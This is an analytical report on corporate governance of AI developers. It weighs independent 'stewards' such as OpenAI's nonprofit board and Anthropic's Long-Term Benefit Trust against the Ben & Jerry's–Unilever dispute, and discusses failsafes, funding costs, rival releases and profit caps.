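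These accounts come mainly from directors who lost a bitter dispute with Altman, and the verdict in Musk's case didn't settle whether they were accurate. Murati's testimony about Altman gives them some support. But even if they are all true, they don't show that a better-informed board would have stopped a release, or that any of these products did serious harm.

Weiss emphasises that outsiders naturally know less than founders because they are not at the company every day. The former directors describe a different problem, a chief executive who withheld information from them or gave them inaccurate information. A founder who misleads a steward makes the steward err more often, so part of what looks like a competence cost of stewardship is a conflict cost of the founder. Giving founders control because stewards know too little would reward founders for withholding information.

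Founders may also know less than Weiss's argument assumes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that jurors heard testimony that Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. The founder of a ten-person startup may have written much of the code, but the chief executive of a company with thousands of employees relies on researchers' reports, as a steward does. The people who know most about a model may be staff whom neither has met.

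### The stewards' backgrounds

Most of the people now overseeing OpenAI and Anthropic are more obviously skilled in policy than in technology. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had eight members in February 2026, according to Weiss. Kolter, who chairs the committee that can stop a release, is a professor of machine learning. D'Angelo and Taylor have run technology companies. The others, besides Altman, were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, a former head of the Gates Foundation and the managing partner of an investment fund.

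The later appointees to Anthropic's trust come from national security, law and economics. Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the company's safety and risk committee, come from the drug industry and government. Both backgrounds are relevant. Drug companies, for example, have to decide whether the evidence about a treatment's side effects is good enough to justify selling it, which is similar to the judgement an AI company makes before a release. But a drug company can usually test a product for one intended use, while people use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything.

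Kolter's position seems the most promising of these, because he has both technical training and a specific power. But he still depends on OpenAI for information about its unreleased models.

### Hiring experts

A steward who lacks technical skill could hire AI researchers to examine a model and explain the results, just as boards routinely hire lawyers and accountants. This should help a good deal. Suppose a steward would be wrong 40% of the time on its own and an expert 10% of the time. If the steward follows the expert in two-thirds of cases, regardless of the product, and uses its own judgement in the rest, its error rate falls to 20%. In the ten-product example, the steward's decisions would then be worth 52 in total, compared with 20 for the insider's, if each harmful product is worth −30. If each is worth −10, the two would tie at 60.

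The steward in this calculation ignores good advice a third of the time because it can't always tell that the advice is good. In a draft of their paper, Goshen and Squire (2016) illustrate the problem with Don, a rich man who hires an expert, Peggy, to choose his shares because he knows nothing about finance. When the shares do badly, she assures him that they will recover. For the same reason that he hired her, Don can't tell whether she is brilliant or making excuses, so he may dismiss a good adviser or keep a bad one. Peggy may respond by choosing worse shares that are easier to explain to him.

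An expert who advises a steward may be similarly tempted to recommend delay whenever she is unsure, since a harmful release could ruin her reputation while few people would notice a good product that never appeared. She might also prefer a standard test that the steward can understand to a better one that it can't. Asking for more reports also takes up researchers' time, which they could otherwise spend making the model safer. Goshen and Squire count the cost of such efforts to avoid mistakes as a competence cost.

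Experts also need access to the company's information, and AI may make chief executives less willing to share it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who needs the board's advice less because he can get advice privately from AI. He tells the directors less, and companies respond by making their boards less independent so that he will share more. Giving the board its own AI tools helps, but not enough to restore efficient oversight. This is a theoretical result about companies in general, but chief executives of AI developers presumably have better access to such advice than most. A steward can't become less independent to get more information, because its role depends on its independence.

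A better solution might be to give the steward information from auditors, or from outside evaluators who work inside the company, so that it doesn't have to depend on management to volunteer bad news. This fits the model in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), which predicts that boards will be less friendly to chief executives when directors can get information easily.

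## The case that stewards can harm both investors and their own mission

Auditors and outside evaluators can help a steward judge better, but they can't remove one who judges badly, and at some companies investors can't either. Fried and Reiter think this makes stewards a danger both to investors and to the causes that stewards are supposed to serve.

### Stewards who answer to nobody

Shareholders can replace an ordinary director who ignores them. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". These stewards still have legal duties, but investors can't use the duties to restrain them because the duties let them put the mission ahead of profit.

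Pay doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can measure how much humanity gained from a delayed AI model. Most critics conclude that stewards will do too little, giving way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but argue that the same lack of discipline also allows stewards to do too much. Unlike a manager with shares, a steward doesn't lose money if she picks a fight and loses, so she may start fights she can't win.

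A company may appoint stewards to accept losses to investors for the public's sake, so such losses don't prove that the stewards have failed. Fried and Reiter therefore look for what they call "double trouble", in which stewards hurt or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed stewards whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

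### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board to secure the deal.

The Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who held one seat, and chose one other director. The nine independent directors elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director.

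Unilever controlled finance and operations. The independent board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and decided where its charitable donations went. It could also block any use of the trademark, including a licence, that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand. The agreement allowed the mission to evolve if it stayed consistent with the company's past aims, such as sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. The company's articles called the mission progressive but "nonpartisan".

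For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board approved flavours that supported Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected. The directors considered suing Unilever at times but did not do so until 2022.

### The 2021 decision and what followed

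An Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. Around 2014 campaigners began urging the board to stop sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal became the board's chair in 2018 and took an increasing interest in the issue. In 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements.

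Fried and Reiter say Israeli law prevented Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the territory. On their reading, Ben & Jerry's could leave the territory only by leaving Israel too.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the territory was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence, which ran to the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that line against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC News that the statement did not reflect their position.

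More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycotted Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued for breach of contract. Ben & Jerry's faced two class actions in Israel, and the country's competition authority opened an investigation. Investors also sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the risks of the boycott, but a court dismissed the case.

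In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territory using the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, but not the English one. He could then keep selling the ice cream for as long as he liked without needing anyone to renew his licence.

The directors sued Unilever the next month, saying it had taken away their control of the brand. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million over two years to humanitarian and human rights groups. Mittal would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, or on the farmers directly.

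The settlement soon led to another dispute. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that it had acted reasonably. After Unilever rejected her next choices too, the directors sued again. They also accused Unilever of blocking their public statements and threatening to dismantle the board, which Unilever denied. Ben & Jerry's also accused its parent of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2025 Unilever cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

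In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited independent directors to nine years on the board, which forced out Mittal and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors.

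If the courts uphold Magnum's changes, the owner had a way to remove the directors all along. Fried and Reiter reply that the changes may be illegal, and that everyone involved, including Unilever, had acted for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed.

### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The figure comes from a fall of up to 6% in July 2021, when Unilever was worth about $150 billion.

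Very little of that fall can safely be attributed to the announcement. The news article Fried and Reiter cite for it appeared on 22 July, three days after the announcement, and its headline attributed a weaker profit outlook to rising commodity prices. They mention that Unilever released disappointing results at around the same time, but they don't try to separate the two effects. They could have done so, for example, by comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days before the results came out.

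They also note that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022. The Reuters headline they cite mentions the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz and a "GSK debacle", meaning Unilever's failed bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, but his fund specialised in underperforming companies, so he probably had other reasons for buying into Unilever.

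The costs directly traceable to the dispute are smaller. Unilever agreed to pay at least $25 million, before legal fees. New York's state pension fund said it would sell $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of the company. Unilever also lost management time and some of its reputation, both hard to price. The directors hurt Unilever's investors, but Fried and Reiter haven't shown that the damage reached billions of dollars.

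Their account of the dispute relies heavily on court papers, in which each side argued its own case. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Whether the directors defeated their own mission

The directors wanted to end sales in the territory, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to continue them. Fried and Reiter say that the directors achieved the opposite of what they had sought. This is a little too strong, because Zinger would presumably have kept selling there if they had renewed his licence, but the directors did lose their chance to stop him later. In return, Ben & Jerry's no longer licensed the business itself, though the directors clearly didn't want this outcome, since they sued to reverse it.

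Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If they misunderstood their power, the 2000 agreement's division of control was part of the problem. It let the directors start a fight over the licence that Unilever could end by giving the business to Zinger. A board that also controlled operations could have carried out its decision, whatever the harm to Unilever.

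Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the mission. Nothing in the company's list of social priorities concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and they doubt that taking a side was nonpartisan. If they are right, the written limits on the mission did not restrain the directors. Such limits would be even less useful at OpenAI, where almost any decision about AI could relate to benefiting humanity.

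### OpenAI as a second case

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as another case in which stewards endangered both investors and their own mission. Investors nearly lost everything when most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports had described as especially concerned about safety, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, and doubt that directors chosen by people with money at stake would have caused such a crisis.

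The evidence that investors suffered is weaker at OpenAI than at Ben & Jerry's. The directors put OpenAI's investors at serious financial risk, but the employee share sale three months later valued the company at nearly three times its value a year earlier.

It is also hard to tell whether the dismissal damaged the mission. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so he might have left even if the board had done nothing. If he and Murati took their concern for safety to new companies, the public may have lost less than OpenAI did. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had motives other than safety. If the directors' real complaint was that Altman had misled them, his return defeated them but didn't necessarily make OpenAI's models more dangerous.

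In both cases, the stewards took a drastic step but lacked the power to see it through, because Unilever could give away the Israeli business and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. A stronger steward might have gotten what it wanted and avoided harming its own mission, but investors might then have lost more. The two cases therefore give investors a better reason than the public to want weaker stewards.

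Fried and Reiter don't expect a repeat at OpenAI soon. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently. Holding OpenAI back would also protect the public less, because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But Fried and Reiter think the risk will grow as new directors arrive and conditions change. In 2000, for example, nobody would have predicted that an ice cream company's board would fight its owner over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

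OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave investors only a small check on stewards. Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12-month period if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. But the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it chooses.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk have avoided this

Some large companies have prospered for decades while controlled by bodies that choose their own members. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income from the company to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and spends its share of the profits on medical research and other causes.

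Fried and Reiter argue that neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk should reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to bring in money for the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who sacrificed profits for other goals. Novo Nordisk's foundation has more to give away when the company does well. But a steward whose mission is to make AI benefit humanity may have to turn down a very profitable product.

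Trustees who choose their own successors don't seem dangerous when their mission depends on profit, so a lack of accountability can't be the whole problem. Anyone can also see whether Hershey's trustees are meeting their goal of getting money to the school. Bodies with a mission also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but these companies avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors.

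OpenAI's Foundation looks slightly more like Hershey's trust than it did in 2023, because it now owns a large stake in the company and can spend the gains on causes its directors favour. Fried and Reiter think this could make the directors less willing to give up profit for safety. They would then be less likely to give up too much, but more likely to give up too little.

### Anthropic's failsafe

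Anthropic's answer to an unaccountable steward is a failsafe that lets a supermajority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who advised on the trust describe the failsafe as one of three ways to amend it. The trustees could also agree on a change with shareholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, with the company's directors.

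The lawyers said this would protect shareholders' interests. They added that the required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. A steward that does well in its early years should therefore be harder to remove later.

Fried and Reiter assume that shareholders could use the failsafe to dismiss the trustees and the directors they elected, but nobody outside Anthropic could check this in May 2026 because the full terms were secret. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority the failsafe required or how quickly that requirement would grow. According to the lawyers, groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough can also sue to enforce the trust's terms, but the required stake and holding period were secret too.

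The secrecy has also drawn criticism from the opposite side. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, complains that Anthropic has not shown its trustees could do anything shareholders dislike. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promises trustees enough independence to balance the public's interests against shareholders'. That promise is hard to judge without knowing the threshold, because shareholders could easily reach 67% if a few large ones agreed, but 95% might be almost impossible.

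Fried and Reiter believe that shareholders would rarely misuse the failsafe. If humanity were really in danger, a supermajority would probably not oppose the trustees strongly enough to remove them. Even a supermajority that wanted to remove them might hold back for fear of public anger or government action. They think the failsafe mostly deters trustees from acting unreasonably.

This is plausible for a disaster that would also kill the shareholders. It is less convincing for the release in the $100 billion example, where other people would bear most of the damage. Those shareholders expected to gain even after accounting for the risk of an accident, so they could agree with the trustees about the danger and still want to overrule them.

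Whether the failsafe helps society depends on shareholders' judgement. Suppose half of a steward's refusals are mistakes that each deprive society of a product worth 10, while the other half each prevent harm of 30. Shareholders overrule 80% of the mistakes and a fraction *q* of the correct refusals. The failsafe's average benefit to society per refusal is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, and its average harm is 0.5 × 30 × *q* = 15*q*, so it helps on balance if *q* is below about 27%. If each correct refusal prevents harm of 1,000, *q* must be below 0.8%.

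Shareholders who are usually right about products may still do great damage by overruling one warning about a catastrophe, so a failsafe that lets them overrule trustees could suit an ice cream company better than an AI developer. The calculation also leaves out warnings that trustees never give because they expect shareholders to overrule them.

### Who could use the failsafe after the listing

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gives the founders more voting power than Fried and Reiter had expected. In February 2026, each of the seven founders seemed to own slightly less than 2% of the company. Fried and Reiter thought these stakes might help the founders protect the trust from other investors, but expected a listing to dilute the stakes. Under the prospectus, the founders will instead hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters whatever their financial stake,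 and new shares will not dilute that vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

If the founders' 50.1% counts in a vote to use the failsafe, other shareholders can never reach a supermajority without them. The founders would need a third of the remaining votes to reach a threshold of two-thirds, half to reach 75%, or 70% to reach 85%.

thezvi, who thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, adds that the employees' special votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Such employees may have less to gain from a risky release than an ordinary shareholder, but they may also trust the founders more than they trust the trustees.

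On this reading, the failsafe no longer gives outside investors the protection that Fried and Reiter describe. Trustees can safely anger investors as long as the founders support them, which may help the mission. But they are much more exposed if they try to stop the founders, which is when the public would most need them to be independent.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust loses its power over the board. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if the trust's special stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. Their duty to consider the public would remain, but without the trustees, nobody independent would be choosing directors who took it seriously.

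### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter point to serious trouble at two of the three companies. By May 2026 the three had operated with stewards for about 35 years in total, most of that at Ben & Jerry's. Two crises in 35 years is a less alarming record than two in three companies, although 35 years is far too short to give a reliable rate. Anthropic has had no public crisis, and Fried and Reiter admit that they don't know whether to credit the failsafe, the people involved or the company's youth.

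Ben & Jerry's is also a distant comparison, because its directors were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Their mistakes about which products to allow could limit customers' choice of ice cream but were unlikely to kill anyone. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity and say they don't know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's investors can't remove its stewards.

When a group chooses its own successors, its members 20 years later may care about very different things from its first members. That could happen with the stewards of an AI company too.

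Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, so Unilever could separate from it. Investors in an AI company may not have that option. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the steward has power over the whole company, so shareholders who want to avoid that power must sell their shares or change what the steward can do.

But those shareholders had some warning. OpenAI told investors in its capped-profit company to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its corporate structure could lead to decisions that reduced the value of the shares it was selling, according to The Straits Times. Investors can allow for that risk by paying less for the shares, but the public has no similar protection if a steward fails to stop a harmful release.

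## What stewards cost a startup, and whether other firms will adopt them

If investors pay less for shares in a company with a steward, the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Weiss thinks the resulting costs are too high for most AI startups, and that the public may bear some of them.

### How a steward could put off investors and founders

Founders know much more than investors about their technology and their own abilities, so investors can't easily tell a promising startup from a poor one. In Weiss's account, control rights make investors more willing to take the risk. A board seat lets an investor watch the company before deciding whether to fund the next round. A veto lets the investor block a bad deal, such as a funding round that the founders want to give to the venture firm behind their last company. Founders worry that an investor might veto a newcomer's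 generous offer to lead the next round itself. The two sides bargain harder over these rights when they trust each other less.

Once a steward holds some of the rights, founders and investors can no longer trade them. Weiss gives the example of selling the company. Venture firms want a say in a sale so that they can prevent one that is too early and too cheap, and get their money out of a startup with poor prospects. If a steward controls any sale, to keep the company from a careless buyer, venture firms lose both protections and may ask for a lower share price. Founders may also work less hard if a steward could replace them over a debatable safety question.

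Suppose a startup needs $10 million and investors value it at $40 million before investing. They get 20% of the shares. If the steward lowers that valuation to $30 million, they get 25%. The founders and staff are worse off, but the startup still has its $10 million and can work just as fast. Society loses only if the startup raises too little, or if the founders lose interest or never start the company.

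Weiss's main worry about hiring is that profit caps make shares less attractive as pay. A steward could have a similar effect without a cap, since shares are worth less if someone may refuse the most profitable products. But some researchers may prefer to work for a company with a steward, so it isn't clear whether hiring would get harder or easier.

Shortages of money and staff slow useful products as well as harmful ones. In the earlier ten-product example, a steward who was wrong 20% of the time produced a value of 52 for society, compared with 20 for an insider who released everything. If the steward also makes the company more likely to fail before it releases anything, society is still better off with the steward as long as the company's chance of survival is more than about 38% of what it would otherwise be. If each harmful product is worth −10 instead of −30, the steward and the insider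 both produce 60, so any extra risk of failure makes the steward the worse choice for society.

Weiss infers these costs from theory and doesn't measure them. He cites research showing that the supply of venture money affects deal terms, and that successful repeat founders get better terms. This supports his view that bargaining power matters, but it doesn't measure what a steward costs. That would require comparing similar startups with and without stewards, and hardly any startups have them.

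He concludes that the idea is "not a defective concept, but a very fragile one". He thinks it works best where a company depends little on outsiders for money and computing power, its stewards are exceptionally competent, and its technology is mature or easy to monitor. The developers of the most powerful models seem to be a poor fit, because they need enormous amounts of money and computing power and their technology is far from mature.

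### The money OpenAI and Anthropic have raised

Investors have nevertheless been eager to fund both companies. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. Its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal reports that six technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, invested another $26 billion in a private placement. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) puts the first day's closing price at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. OpenAI's 2025 financing from SoftBank was the largest any startup had raised, according to the headline of a report that Weiss cites.

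A steward doesn't prevent a company from raising money, but it may make raising money more expensive. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had yet to issue. If investors had valued the company 5% lower because of the trust, the discount would have been more than $75 billion, and nobody could have seen it in the share price.

Investors may also have paid so much because they expect the trust to do very little. thezvi thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Weiss expects that a startup with a weak steward can improve its reputation through a token effort to protect the public, without giving up much. In that case, the startup might see no significant loss until the steward first refused something valuable.

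By then Anthropic could find it hard to pay its bills. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. The cash it held in September and the money from the listing and private placement would cover roughly a quarter of that. The rest has to come from future revenue, which a refusal could reduce, or from investors, who may be less willing to invest after seeing the steward refuse.

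The listing is also a poor test of Weiss's argument about control. A Los Angeles Times columnist complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. That would be largely true even without the trust, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders also need control less than a venture firm does, because they can sell their shares the same day if they dislike a decision, while a venture firm in a young startup may be stuck for years.

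OpenAI's investors reportedly demanded a new structure in 2024, which is more direct evidence of a cost. But the plan would reportedly also have removed the profit caps, so it's hard to tell how much the investors objected to the steward itself.

Weiss replies that OpenAI and Anthropic are celebrities. He compares OpenAI's early staff to the 1992 US Olympic basketball team, which included Michael Jordan and Magic Johnson. Investors may gladly accept a strange structure for the chance to fund such people, but an unknown founder who asked for the same terms might get no money.

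This is a good reason not to require stewards at every AI startup, the policy Weiss is mainly questioning. A small startup that makes music playlists, for example, probably doesn't need one. The objection is weaker for the largest developers. Building the most powerful models takes sums that only a celebrity could raise, so the companies best able to take on a steward may also be the ones that most need one.

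### What other AI companies have chosen

Fan and Nguyen count Musk's xAI as a third leading AI startup with an unusual structure, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk formed it as a Nevada benefit corporation, according to Weiss. That status affects what directors may consider but not who elects them, so it didn't by itself give xAI a steward. Fried and Reiter name Google, Meta, the combined SpaceX and xAI, and China's DeepSeek as OpenAI's other competitors, but include none of them in their list of companies with stewards who can override investors.

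OpenAI inherited its steward from its time as a charity, and Anthropic's has a failsafe that lets investors remove it. By Fried and Reiter's count, no AI company has deliberately created a steward that its investors can't remove. They predict that few companies of any kind will create one after the crises at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

They will probably be right, though perhaps for other reasons. The costs Weiss describes would discourage companies even if every steward had behaved perfectly, and many founders would rather keep control. If the crises are the main deterrent, some companies will probably still adopt stewards with a failsafe. If cost or founders' wishes matter more, even stewards with a failsafe will probably remain rare.

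Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on most companies to install stewards voluntarily, at least without a failsafe that would weaken the stewards. A law requiring stewards would change how much they cost a startup as well as how many startups have them. Investors who dislike stewards can now fund an AI startup without one. If every AI startup had one, those investors would have to accept it or put their money into another industry or country.

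### One steward for several startups

Weiss imagines professional stewards shared by several startups, who might hold control rights or only advise boards. They would cost each startup less than a steward of its own. If a good team of evaluators costs $6 million a year, a startup with 20 employees can't afford it, but 12 startups could pay $500,000 each. The team could also reuse a test it developed for one client on another client's product.

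A professional steward might also worry investors less, because they could estimate from its past decisions how often it would refuse a release. They can't do that with trustees who have never refused anything.

Weiss mentions the savings but not the risks. A steward that depends on fees from startups has a reason to please them, especially if founders can choose a more lenient competitor. It would then have a financial interest in its own decisions, which stewardship was supposed to avoid. Paying stewards from a common fund, and not letting startups choose their steward, might help.

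Startups might also refuse to show their unreleased models to a body that oversees their rivals. And a shared steward would repeat its mistakes at each startup. Suppose three startups develop similar dangerous products, and any steward has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The chance that the danger is missed at all three is 0.8% if they have separate stewards who err independently, and 20% if they share one.

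### When a rival releases the product anyway

A steward's refusal may do little good if another company releases the same thing. Fried and Reiter expect companies without stewards to quickly take up the profitable opportunities that companies with stewards abandon, in which case one or two stewards in the industry would achieve very little.

Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that a steward blocks a product that would cause 30 units of harm, and that a rival has a 0.8 probability of releasing an equivalent product. The expected harm from the rival is 0.8 × 30 = 24 units, so the steward reduces expected harm by only 6 units. The steward's company still loses all the profit from the product.

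Rivals also limit the damage from a steward's mistakes. If the steward wrongly blocks a product worth 10, the same rival supplies it with probability 0.8, so society's expected loss is 2. Rivals therefore reduce both the public benefit when a steward blocks the right product and the public harm when it blocks the wrong one, but the steward costs investors as much as before.

Refusing to release a product could increase expected harm if a more careless rival would then release its own version. Suppose the rival's version would do harm of 50, and the rival would release it only if the steward refused. The expected harm after a refusal is 40, compared with 30 from releasing the original product, so the steward would do better to release it. However, managers who wanted a release would have good reason to exaggerate how careless their rivals were.

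A company's refusal does more good if its rival needs time to catch up. Six months might be enough to fix a weakness that the product would have exploited, or to warn the people it would have hurt. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes a September essay in which Amodei argued that an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". But he was writing about an industry-wide slowdown, and one company's refusal would usually cause a much shorter delay.

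A refusal could also make rivals more cautious. If it lowered the chance of a rival's release from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected harm prevented would rise from 6 to 15. Officials might take the refusal seriously because the company had given up money to make it, and they could then ban the product for everyone. Rivals might also hold back for fear of lawsuits. Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that these companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a rival released a product after another company's steward had publicly called it dangerous, it would be harder for the rival to claim it didn't know the risk. All of these effects require the steward to explain its refusal publicly, which the company may not want.

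There is little evidence that restraint spreads in this way. No steward at OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have refused a release, so rivals have had no example to follow. Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that was one chief executive agreeing with another, not a company responding to a steward. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

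The clearest example of influence between companies is one of a safety commitment weakening rather than spreading. Fried and Reiter blame competition for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to loosen its pledge to pause.

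## Profit caps, legal forms and funding terms meant to protect stewards

A company can change how much its investors and staff stand to gain from a release, what its shareholders can sue over, and how much damage any one funder could do by leaving, though it can't do much about its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried versions of all three changes.

### OpenAI's profit caps

A profit cap is meant to reduce the reward for pushing a steward towards profit by limiting how much investors and employees can gain. Weiss's reasoning is that most of them will give up some money to protect the public, but may stop doing so if they could gain enough. OpenAI's cap also served the company's original charitable aim, because any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit.

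OpenAI's first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a podcast on OpenAI's structure. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps, including one of 20 times for Microsoft's first $1 billion.

Some critics thought these caps were too high to matter. Luigi Zingales, one of the economists behind the theory of amoral drift, described a cap of 100 times the investment as "almost infinite return" on his podcast. But investors later pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, which suggests that some of them expected their returns to reach the limit. Zingales's guest Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, thought anyone worried about a cap that high must expect profits of well over a trillion dollars. She also pointed out that OpenAI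 had been raising plenty of money with the cap in place.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the capped-profit model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, though the company didn't publish the details. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion and will get more if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

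Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI pays out in total. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take the first $1 trillion of profit, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The stake is worth more unless total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

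The caps also gave the nonprofit a financial incentive to favour unlikely bets with very large payoffs, because in this example it would earn money only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Ordinary shares give the nonprofit something to lose if a bet fails, but they also reward it for releases that would have earned it nothing under the caps.

### How a cap can turn an owner against a safety feature

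Weiss accepts that a cap helps when a release would enrich shareholders at the public's expense. But he objects that a cap can make an owner oppose safety measures that are also good for business.

In his example, two people each own half of a startup that they expect to sell for $100 million. Its managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit the public, and either owner can veto it. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. The average price is then $105 million. An owner whose profits aren't capped can therefore expect her half to rise from $50 million to $52.5 million, and will approve the feature even if she doesn't care about the public.

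The other owner has a cap, and his view depends on where it is. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| His cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if the price falls to 90 | Payout if the price rises to 120 | Average payout with the feature | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | −2.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | +2.5 |

With a cap of $5 million he gets the same amount whatever happens, so even slight concern for the public would lead him to approve the feature. With a cap of $500 million he has the same reasons to approve it as his partner, because the cap never affects him. With a cap of $50 million, however, he would share in the loss if the price fell, but the nonprofit would take his gain if it rose. He will therefore veto the feature unless he cares enough about the public to accept an expected loss of $2.5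 million.

Only a fairly narrow range of caps causes this problem. With the same figures, the owner loses money on average only if his cap is between $45 million and $55 million. But a company can't easily avoid that range when it sets a cap, because it doesn't know what its shares will be worth years later. A cap that looks unreachable in one funding round could be close to the shares' expected value a few rounds later.

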